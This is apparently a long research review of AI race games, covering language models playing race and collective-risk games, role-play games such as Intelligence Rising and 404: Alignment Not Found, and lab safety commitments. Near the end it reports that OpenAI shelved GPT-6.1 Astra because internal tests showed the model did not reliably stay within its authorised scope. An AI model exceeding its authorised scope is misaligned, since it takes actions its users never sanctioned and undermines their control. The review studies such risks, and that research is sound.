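These exploratory findings are best treated as hypotheses for the next experiment. Researchers who search through many possible patterns will find some by chance. Each move also depends on everything before it, so the regressions can't separate the effect of a rival's Unsafe move from the effect of whatever provoked it. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both problems. A better test would pair people with a computer that chose its moves at random, or give a randomly chosen player a head start.

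### Seven language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in those rounds.

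The next table shows Unsafe moves at each level of maximum risk. The figures for people leave out round 1, and each figure for a language model comes from only ten races.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
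| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent, but its choices depended heavily on the risk. It chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. At the lower risk, a pair of players does better if both always choose Unsafe, earning 61 points each instead of the 59 they would earn if both always chose Safe. At the higher risk, always choosing Safe is better for the pair, earning each player 59 points instead of 7.

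A model can also match the human average without playing the way people do. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the facts' combined influence on the predictions for people, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

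They also sorted the sequences of play into eleven recurring patterns. The human participants produced all eleven, whereas every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A simulation that replaced the people with copies of one model would therefore lose most of the variety in human play, even if its average was right.

### Knowing the rules without following the race

A model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested whether a language model understood the rules, using its 685 answers to questions about the race. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven, so its mistakes don't show how well those models, such as Claude Opus 5, understood the game.

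| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Look up the points for one round | 100% |
| Work out the final score | 53% |
| Reconstruct the state of the race from past moves | 37% |
| Update the state after another round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could answer a question about the rules by finding the right sentence in its instructions. To reconstruct the state of the race, it had to apply those rules to every past move and add up the results. Suppose a company with a maximum risk of 60 percent has played Unsafe, Safe, Unsafe, Unsafe, Safe and Safe. It has taken 3 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 7.5 steps, and its risk so far is 3/6 × 60 = 30 percent. A model that leaves out one move gets both figures wrong, even if it can answer questions about the rules correctly.

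If a calculation has eight steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole calculation right only 43 percent of the time. Accumulated errors can't fully explain the results, though, because the model did even worse at updating the race by one round, which should take fewer steps. Arithmetic was at least part of the problem, since accuracy rose from 52 to 76 percent when the questions came with a correct calculation.

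During the races themselves, the prompt gives players the current state, but they still have to work out where a move would lead. A player that can't do this may choose Safe because the word sounds better, or Unsafe because it has a higher payoff in the current round. Researchers couldn't tell the reason from the player's moves alone.

### Wording, labels and personas

If a model is responding to the incentives, its play should stay the same when the description changes but the rules don't. Pham and colleagues tested this by presenting the race through eight stories and replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. When P stood for Safe, six of the stories changed how often the model played Unsafe, by up to 34 percentage points compared with an abstract version of the game. When Q stood for Safe, none of them did. The model in this test could update the state of the race correctly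 only 12.5 percent of the time, so its choices are weak evidence of how it would balance safety against speed.

In another test, players received a card listing the immediate consequences of each combination of moves. They chose Unsafe 61 percent of the time with the card and 52 percent without it. With only 30 races in each condition, that difference could be due to chance.

Personas, which are short descriptions in the prompt of the executive the model is supposed to play, had a much larger effect. Replacing the most cautious persona with the most risk-loving one increased Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The choice people made in the gambling task was almost unrelated to how they raced (a correlation of −0.015). A persona works more like an instruction than like the attitude toward risk that people brought to the experiment, so a designer who assigns bold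 and careful personas has largely decided how the models will play.

### Races with three to five companies

Only two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time.

These figures don't isolate the effect of extra competitors, because the points also change with the size of the group. If N companies all play Safe, each gets 4/N − 1 points a round, which is 1 with two companies, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. If they all play Unsafe, each gets 4/N points, which is still 0.8 with five companies. A cleaner test would hold the points per company constant as the number of companies grows.

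The larger races also show why the effect of falling behind is hard to measure. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. With the more risk-loving personas, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that many of these leaders were ahead because they had already played Unsafe more often. The human data have the same problem, since players can only get ahead by playing Unsafe.

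### When everyone can lose

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tests what people do when a disaster would hurt the whole group. Six people each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, each person puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps what they haven't contributed. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent. The public good is protection from the loss, and contributions combine under the threshold rule.

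About half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a later experiment that repeated the 90 percent version. The money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so participants had a reason to contribute besides their own earnings.

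An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves each person with €20. If nobody contributes, each person expects €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. At 10 percent risk, reaching the target would have left people poorer on average, so missing it was not a harmful failure to cooperate. At 90 percent, reaching the target leaves each person €16 better off on average, but half the groups still missed it.

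Even at that level of risk, contributing benefits an individual only if it decides whether the group succeeds, as in LaCroix and Mohseni's threshold game. If the other five contribute €100 in total, the sixth person keeps €20 by contributing the last €20 but can expect to keep only €4 by contributing nothing. People therefore have to agree on who pays as well as recognise the danger.

Labs in a race with a shared hazard are tempted both to get ahead and to leave safety to others. Milinski and colleagues offer no prize for having more than the rest of the group, and Fernández Domingos and Han leave out the shared loss. Neither experiment can therefore show whether the two temptations make each other worse, as they do in Gan's model.

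A designer could combine them by letting the winner's setback wipe out both companies in the two-company race. Safe play by the winner would then protect the loser too, as under the winner's rule. Companies would also no longer gain by losing on purpose. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a company that stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival would expect 1.7 points instead of 16.6. But a company that plays Unsafe once against a Safe rival would still expect 103 points at 60 percent risk, as before. The loser would also have little to lose unless the designer gave both companies something valuable at the start.

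### Language models that contribute when there is no danger

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play Milinski's game with units instead of euros. Each group consisted of six copies of the same model, and the researchers varied the risk from zero to certainty in eleven steps. Four of the models contributed close to the equal share of 20 at every level of risk above zero, including 10 percent, where no human group had reached the target.

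Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, although a contribution then cost the player money and helped nobody. The table shows how much they contributed with the original instructions and with neutral wording that told the model to care only about its own cash. The last column covers all levels of risk under the original instructions.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk | The same, with a cash goal | Groups that reached the target |
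|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

The original instructions said that the group "must" reach the target. Changing this to neutral wording alone made little difference to most models, but stating the goal did. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units when it was 10 percent and 20.1 when it was 90 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing when there was no risk but went back to about 20 units when it was 10 percent.

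A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, so contributing about the same amount at every risk level above zero doesn't prove that a model is ignoring the stakes. Huynh and colleagues also asked the models whether contributing the equal share and reaching the target would pay more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Three models usually answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same, which a comprehension test alone would have missed.

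Qwen3-235B failed for a different reason. It usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. If the other five players each contribute their final 2 units, the sixth has 22 left and can keep 20 for certain by contributing too. If it contributes nothing, it keeps an average of 22 × 0.9 = 19.8 when the risk is 10 percent. Withholding the last 2 units is therefore a mistake at that risk and a much worse one at higher risks.

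This habit also caused groups of other models to miss the target. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached it, but when one Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups did. The Gemini players contributed exactly their share, which left no margin for a missing contribution. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 contributed more than they needed to, so they could make up the shortfall. The failures came from Qwen3-235B's behaviour in the final round, though a designer who saw only the failures might blame free riding in general.

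Games between copies of the same model also can't show how it responds to different players, so Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five scripted players. If those five never contribute, the model can't reach the target alone and should contribute nothing, but every model contributed something. Some of these contributions may have been reasonable attempts to find out what the other players would do. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed more than 11 units after the target had become impossible to reach. The players had to work out the total from past moves, so arithmetic errors might explain some of the contributions they made after a group had already reached its target.

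### Checking a game with hidden alignment spending

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) contains a game that is closer to hidden alignment work. Ten language models each privately contribute up to 20 tokens a round to a shared project. The project pays nothing until their total contributions reach a threshold of 800 tokens, which the players don't know. After that, it pays every player 40 tokens a round. If they all contribute the maximum, they reach the threshold in four rounds and earn back their contributions in two more. A player that contributed nothing would receive the same 40 tokens, but no player gains by being ahead of the others.

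Before adding a race to the four-lab public-goods game, a designer would need to know whether the players respond to its incentives. The designer can test this by changing the return on contributions. Each contributed unit normally pays every lab 0.4. At zero, contributing helps nobody, and at 1.2, it is profitable whatever the other labs do. A model that contributes the same amount in all three versions isn't responding to the payoffs. The designer should also tell the model whether to maximise its own payoff or the group's. Otherwise, the designer can't tell whether a contribution reflects a misunderstanding or a different goal.

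A model may also favour the budget called "alignment" over the one called "capability" because the name sounds more responsible. Running the game with neutral names, and then swapping them, would show how much the names affect its choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two logically equivalent descriptions of a game in which survival depends on how many players choose each option. One description emphasises individual survival and the other emphasises the survival of the group.

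A group can contribute too much. In the collective-risk game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the group earns most when exactly enough players contribute to prevent the disaster, because any further contribution is wasted. Experimenters should therefore record the group's earnings and whether it avoided disaster, as well as its contributions.

The number of games matters more than the number of moves. Four labs that play ten rounds make 40 decisions, but each decision after the first round may depend on earlier ones, so together they count as one observation of how a race unfolds. Pham and colleagues treat the whole race as the unit of evidence. They also mark a race as contaminated if a model gives even one unreadable answer, because the move that the software substitutes can affect every later round.

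## Board games, role-play and open-ended simulations

Board games and role-play give players much more freedom than the experiments in the previous section. But the designers have to decide what each move leads to, so their assumptions can shape the result.

### Intelligence Rising

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State developed Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, describes four to six rounds of about half an hour each. In every round, each team assigns its researchers to AI projects and takes two other actions, at least one of them in public. A team might hack a rival, propose a law or send troops. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others chose.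 A facilitator then decides what happens using six-sided dice, on which a 5 or 6 counts as a success.

A team wins if it safely develops a transformative AI system, or if it leads the others by three points in military, cyber, financial or "soft" power for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops a transformative system without adequate safety measures.

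Teams contribute to safety by assigning researchers to safety projects instead of capability projects. Other teams can use the results if the researchers publish them, but each transformative system still needs its own safety roll. Several teams often finish such a system in the last round, and one unsafe system ruins the ending, as under the weakest-link rule. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 64 percent with two systems and 51 percent with three.

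*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, and groups their observations into twelve recurring patterns. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important while assigning most of their own researchers to capability, then hurried to fill the gaps in their safety work just before deployment. Espionage was widespread, and in quite a few sessions the trailing side attacked the leader. Only a few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one team usually broke it.

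In almost every session, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy a transformative system whether it wanted to wait. According to the facilitators, no team ever delayed because of safety concerns, although many players knew a lot about the risks of AI. One session seems to have been an exception. The team playing China had already gained a decisive advantage and spent years checking its system before fully deploying it. That fits the race models, because a team that no longer fears its rivals loses little by waiting.

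Some of the twelve patterns follow partly from the rules. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and they made the companies' new products cause problems for unprepared governments. These choices help explain why governments were usually late to react. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how governments could regulate advanced AI, but the paper leaves out the sessions that used it, so its finding about slow governments does not cover them.

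The rules also make agreements fragile. After the teams sign one, the facilitator may privately ask each team whether it will comply or try to cheat, which reminds them all that cheating is possible. Even if each of four teams cheats only 20 percent of the time, at least one will cheat 59 percent of the time.

### Race to AGI

In *Race to AGI*, Abecassis (2024) describes a board game he designed for a course on AI governance. The players run American labs and compete for prestige and income. They also have to stay ahead of foreign rivals, avoid a takeover by the US government, and avoid losing control of an unaligned AI.

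Abecassis wanted players to feel the pressure that real labs are under. He describes a feedback loop in which better products bring a lab revenue and prestige, which attract the investment and talent it needs to build the next product. Because of this loop, a lab gives up more when it contributes to safety early. If each unit spent on products returns 1.2 units in the following round, and the lab reinvests everything, spending a unit on alignment in round 1 leaves the lab about 2.1 units poorer by round 5, compared with one unit if it waits until round 5 to spend it. A player who wants to win will put off alignment work for as long as possible, as the companies in Intelligence Rising tended to do.

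The foreign rivals also give players reason to disagree about whether restraint is a public good. If all the American labs slow down, they may be less likely to lose control of an AI but more likely to fall behind a foreign competitor.

### 404: Alignment Not Found

*404 ALIGNMENT NOT FOUND* (Becerra, Khatri and colleagues, 2026) presents a game for four to eight players, who play employees of the same lab. In each round, every player secretly chooses TRAIN or SAFE. TRAIN earns a player Credit, which everyone can see, but raises a shared Doom track, while SAFE lowers it. After the players reveal their choices, they discuss them and vote to fire someone.

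One or two players are secretly Accelerationists, who want the lab to release its model whatever the consequences. The others, called Aligned researchers, try to find and fire them before Doom gets too high, but they also want Credit for themselves.

Credit in this game is like a public capability score. Players soon learn what others chose but not why, so an Aligned researcher who free rides on everyone else's caution looks just like an Accelerationist who wants a disaster. Unlike competing labs, players can vote to fire one another, which lets them punish one person without giving up on safety themselves.

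Before testing the game on people, Becerra and colleagues had language models play it and adjusted the rules in response. The Aligned researchers' success depended heavily on the version.

| Version that the language models played | Games won by the Aligned researchers |
|---|---|
| Six players, one Accelerationist | 100% |
| Eight players, two Accelerationists | 80% |
| Doom also rises by itself, fatalistic wording | 20% |
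| Doom also rises by itself, wording that stresses containment | 100% |
| The version they then adopted | 40% |
| The same, with a limit on how far one training run can move Doom | 70% |

The designers wanted a close contest and changed the rules until they got one, so a win rate of 70 percent is weak evidence of how often careful researchers would prevail in a real lab. The jump from 20 to 100 percent when the wording changed is also a reason for caution about using language models as players. When the designers' classmates played, their main complaint was that the rules were too complicated, an objection the models never raised. Becerra and colleagues then removed the limit in the bottom row because it took too long to explain.

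### Language models that play their own developers

A 2026 simulation has no human players. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. The companies compete for computing power, capital and influence. Each turn represents a year, during which a company can take up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's influence.

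No action on the list is alignment research. Instead, a jury of three language models (a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model) gives each company an alignment score for its behaviour that year. The company's result depends on this score and on a formula that rewards resources. The jury also rates the world's prosperity, but this doesn't count towards any company's result. Good behaviour therefore earns a company a private reward, and the simulation has no public good that a company could benefit from without contributing to it.

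The companies choose their actions simultaneously but always report them truthfully, and the jury reads their reasoning before the actions take effect, so nothing important is hidden either. The designers found that giving the alignment score more weight encouraged honest messages and restraint in acquiring computing power, while giving resources more weight encouraged companies to accumulate them. This is a useful check that the models respond to incentives, but it also means the designers can produce cooperation or competition by changing a single number.

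The researchers ran the simulation a few dozen times, for three simulated years each, and regard the results as preliminary. Claude improved its score the most from its starting point. That could be because of the model, Anthropic's starting resources and values, or the jury, which includes a Claude model but no DeepSeek model. Having the four models take turns playing each company would separate the first two explanations, and replacing the judges would test the third. Prosperity ratings were higher in runs where the companies exchanged messages, but since no company could lie about its actions, this doesn't show that talking would help labs that can hide what they do.

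### How the rules compare

Abecassis's summary sets out a theme and not a full set of rules, so the table compares the other three games.

| | Intelligence Rising | 404: Alignment Not Found | Language models as their developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays | Teams of people, as two states and two companies | Four to eight people, as employees of one lab | Four language models, as four companies |
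| What is public | At least one action per team in each round | Credit, Doom and past choices | All actions, once taken |
| What is secret | Other actions and research, if a team wishes | Who is an Accelerationist | Only the current turn's plans |
| How safety combines | Shared research, then the weakest link among finished systems | Sum, with a danger level of 10 | No common level of safety |
| Who loses in a disaster | Everyone | The Aligned researchers, while the Accelerationists win | The rules include no disaster |
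| Whether deals bind | No, but verification makes cheating harder | No | No |
| Who decides outcomes | A facilitator with dice | Fixed rules, cards and votes | Formulas and a jury of language models |

None of the three quite matches a race in which labs publish capability and hide alignment work. Intelligence Rising comes closest, because a company can publicly promise safety while secretly assigning its researchers to capability. But it also includes governments and armies, which makes it hard to tell how the companies would behave on their own.

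### When a trailing player no longer minds losing

A rule that everyone loses in a disaster, meant to make players careful, may not work on a player who expects to lose anyway.

In one session of Intelligence Rising, all four teams signed an agreement to stop most capability research. China then built up a large lead in cyber power. The United States agreed to ignore some forbidden research at Alphabet, but Alphabet went further by openly developing AGI. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters. The Americans offered to submit to China but lost the dice roll, so they supported Alphabet's attempt to finish its AGI, even though it might have killed everyone. One American player later regretted not realising sooner that another team's victory was better than a disaster.

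The player's reasoning comes down to a single number. Let winning be worth 1 to a team, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory v. (In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, v is one minus enmity.) Suppose that if the trailing team holds back, its rival wins safely 90 percent of the time and there is a disaster 10 percent of the time. If it gambles, each side wins 20 percent of the time and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. Gambling is better for the trailing team when

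0.2 + 0.2v > 0.9v,

which means that v is below about 0.29. A player who cares only about winning has a v of zero and will always gamble, even though this makes a disaster six times as likely.

Designers can raise v by giving every surviving team some points. At v = 0.4, the trailing team expects 0.36 from holding back and 0.28 from gambling. But a designer who sets the number of points also decides whether trailing players will gamble. Running the game with several values of v would be more informative, because players may not weigh the points exactly as in the formula, and the results would show where they switch between gambling and holding back.

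*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer, considers giving each faction its own goal and making all the human factions lose if the AI achieves its goal. This has the same weakness, because a faction that can no longer reach its own goal has nothing more to lose if the AI succeeds. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found a better remedy within the game, which they came to see as critical: an agreement between rival states to guarantee one another's autonomy after one develops transformative AI. Such a guarantee raises v by making second place tolerable, provided the trailing state believes it.

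### When the facilitator decides the result

Players in Intelligence Rising can attempt almost anything, so the facilitator has to judge how likely each attempt is to succeed. The three facilitators acknowledge that they ruled differently on some matters, including whether a government could take over a company and how safe an advanced AI system was.

Small differences in how many dice a facilitator allows have large effects. If an action needs only one success, it works 33 percent of the time with one die and 70 percent of the time with three. A facilitator who thinks a government takeover is realistic can more than double its chance of success by allowing two extra dice.

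Even when facilitators rule consistently, their assumptions can shape the results. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The facilitators then report that China tends to coordinate its companies better because it can nationalise them more easily. This may well be true of the real countries, but the sessions aren't independent evidence for it, because the facilitators made nationalisation harder for the United States.

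The problem is greater when players have no fixed resources. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes a preview of The Endgame, a game by D. Scott Phoenix in which about 40 people represent AI companies, governments, investors, the public and AI itself. Players declare their actions, and the game master decides what follows. According to the essay, players couldn't tell what the game master would allow, such as whether a company could build a chip factory in one turn. The essay recommends limiting each faction's actions by its computing power, talent, capital, infrastructure and manufacturing capacity. One participant wished the game could respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that the game master had time only for quick decisions.

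A jury of language models spreads the decisions over three judges, but they may share blind spots. In the 2026 simulation, earlier judges also made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing resource limits, but these mistakes stopped after the designers switched to newer models. A simple test for human facilitators would be to have two of them rule on the same actions separately and publish how often they disagree. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising regularly shared lessons, which probably made their rulings more alike, but it also makes their agreement about the twelve patterns weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

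### When players want a good story

People who spend an afternoon playing a game usually want something to happen. A successful pause is safe but dull, and no player will suffer if a risky plan fails.

In the session described above, the player representing China had fantasized about invading the United States before they had a reason in the game to do it. An American player noticed that avoiding a disaster should have mattered more than who won, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game. The facilitator called the session the most entertaining he had run since the game went online. A desire for excitement would have led to many of the same choices as a desire to win the race, though this doesn't mean that the players behaved unrealistically.

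Designers also change rules for the sake of the story. In an early version of 404, the game ended as soon as Doom reached 10. Becerra and colleagues disliked this because the endings felt "like accidents rather than climaxes". They changed the rule so that only a training run can end the game, and players get one round to bring Doom back down after it passes the limit. Players now face a tense final choice between saving the world and taking one last Credit. They also learn to expect a warning and a chance to recover, whereas in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster can happen at any moment while the hazard is above zero.

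Players' wish to do good can push results toward safety. In almost every session of Intelligence Rising, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suggest that this might reflect the players' personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Five of the 43 sessions took place at Effective Altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI risk. After each round, a designer could privately ask players whether they chose a move because it helped them win, suited their character, seemed right to them personally, or made the game more fun. Their answers wouldn't be fully reliable, but they would show which moves most need a second explanation.

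### Do these games teach anything?

The designers believe that playing a race teaches people things that reading about it doesn't. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox drew on more than 30 early events and called role-play a promising way to explore possible futures and train people to think about them. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the game is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. SXSW London announced a session, *Decision-Making at the Edge*, in which experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and the charity behind Intelligence Rising present games as a tool for AI governance. Its organisers argue that traditional forecasting tools are too slow to keep up with AI.

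Intelligence Rising's facilitators report that many players leave more willing to discuss very large changes from AI, more aware of computer security and less confident that one actor's good intentions will be enough. But these are impressions from talking to players during and just after sessions. The facilitators completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and the same people designed the game, ran it and analysed it. In 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* announced a separate evaluation based on surveys and interviews, which the journal version still described as forthcoming in February 2025.

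A change of belief isn't necessarily learning, because a vivid game could also persuade people of something false. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and co-creator Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), that he wanted members of the Trump administration to play it and see the need for coordination. A fair test would randomly assign people to play or to spend the same amount of time discussing a written briefing, then question both groups several weeks later. Some questions should have answers that don't depend on the designers' views, such as how a particular method of verification works.

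Such a test would also show whether longer games are worth the time. Intelligence Rising takes four or five hours, and Gruetzemacher says attempts to make it much shorter haven't worked. The participant who wanted better rulings in The Endgame thought they had learned about as much from its hour and a half as from another AI exercise that lasted more than six hours.

The claim that games reveal new options and problems needs less evidence, because a single session can reveal a loophole. The four teams that agreed to stop capability research realised only after signing that companies outside the agreement would carry on. While they hurriedly revised the text, the player representing China left out a promise not to hack the others, and the Americans signed without noticing. Anyone drafting a real agreement can check for both mistakes, even if they rarely occur in play.

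Researchers could test whether games are better at this than ordinary discussion by asking players and a separate discussion group to list possible policies and weaknesses before and after a session. Experts who didn't know which group had written each list could then count the useful ideas. Discussion might do better in some cases, since the facilitators found that players on government teams often struggled to invent effective policies and needed advice from outside experts.

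## What the games can and cannot show about real labs

How closely a game must resemble the AI industry depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Showing that a certain kind of race could happen takes much less evidence than predicting what a particular company will do.

### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is possible | Firms may keep racing even when each expects to lose by it | A consistent model with believable assumptions |
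| An effect has a certain direction | More competitors mean less alignment work | The same result under different assumptions, and comparisons between real cases |
| An effect has a certain size | The prize for leading causes most of the extra danger | Measurements of the numbers that go into the model |
| A named lab will act in a certain way | A particular lab will delay its next model | That lab's options, payoffs, beliefs and information, and a record of successful forecasts |

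Race models are best at showing that a mechanism is possible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used one consistent model to refute the idea that a rational firm would never join a race it expected to leave it worse off. The evidence about the direction of effects is more mixed. More firms mean less safety in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but Polborn finds the opposite when the riskiest player alone determines the danger. Applying either result to AI requires first finding out how labs' contributions combine to determine the danger in the industry.

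Claims about the size of an effect need data that may not exist yet. Gan's estimate of how much danger the contest causes depends on κ, the decisiveness of the contest, which he set to fit the race he had assumed. Nobody can measure κ directly, because no lab has won the final prize. Researchers could measure how much business a lab gains by releasing the best model a month before its rivals, but those customers might leave a month later.

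Real events can help researchers choose between models if the events are more likely under one model than another. Suppose someone thinks the labs are equally likely to be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and then hears a chief executive call for a joint slowdown. If such a call has an 80 percent chance of happening in a stag hunt and a 60 percent chance in a prisoner's dilemma, the probability of a stag hunt rises only from 50 to 57 percent. If instead one lab slows down and its rivals follow, which has a 40 percent chance in a stag hunt and a 5 percent chance in a prisoner's dilemma, the probability rises from 50 to 89 percent. These figures are invented, but much of the public evidence about AI labs is like the chief executive's call, which is likely in either game and so does little to show which one the labs are in.

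### Does alignment work cost a lab capability?

In most race games, labs can only put more resources into alignment by putting fewer into capability. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that safety work is often hard to separate from making a better product. Chatbots that invent facts put off customers, especially businesses that need them for important work, so a company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage. Competition should therefore encourage labs to fix the faults that customers notice.

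Trout doesn't think this applies to catastrophes. They are rare and uncertain, so a lab that works to prevent them gains no reliable advantage over its rivals, and it has to pay long before anyone benefits. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports that labs rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer wanted a much higher one. Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. A change of wording is weak evidence for that, and the experts were giving opinions on priorities, not reporting what labs spend. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund his research.

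OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of safety apart. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved the release in September because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). One explanation is product quality, since few businesses would give an AI access to their files and accounts if it might exceed its instructions. Another, based on the model by Armstrong and colleagues, is that a lab can be careful when it has a lead. OpenAI had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks earlier, so it could wait without leaving its customers with an old product.

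A better test would be whether a lab withholds a model whose only fault is a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Customers would love such a model, so product quality couldn't explain the decision to withhold it.

Withholding a model from the public also doesn't stop a lab from using it internally. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. If they do, the gap between what labs have built and what their rivals can see will grow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wider gap makes it harder for labs to keep a promise to go slowly.

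In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another way that safety can benefit a lab. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

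A lab earns this reward only if outsiders can see the practice. In the four-lab game, suppose each visible unit of alignment work also brings a lab 0.8 in recruits and customers. A lab gets back 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 for a visible unit, more than the 1 it would get by keeping it, but still only 0.4 for a hidden unit. The lab would publish safety research and neglect work that it had to keep secret, such as some of its security work.

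Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, so he accepts that some safety measures weaken a lab's position. He also concedes that although a leading company has more influence over the others, being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration, because even the labs' best practices are, in his view, far from good enough. He also worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about what attracts people.

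### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to this. About six anonymous sources told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024. Two years later, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

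OpenAI denies breaking its promise. In 2024 it told a group of US senators that it had always intended the 20 percent for safety work across the whole company and was still honouring the commitment.

Outsiders could hardly settle this dispute, because OpenAI never explained how it would measure the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether to expect equal amounts each year or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. If the team got 1 percent in its first year, OpenAI might have been breaking its promise or planning to provide the rest later. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 10 percent of the total after one year and 2.5 percent after three.

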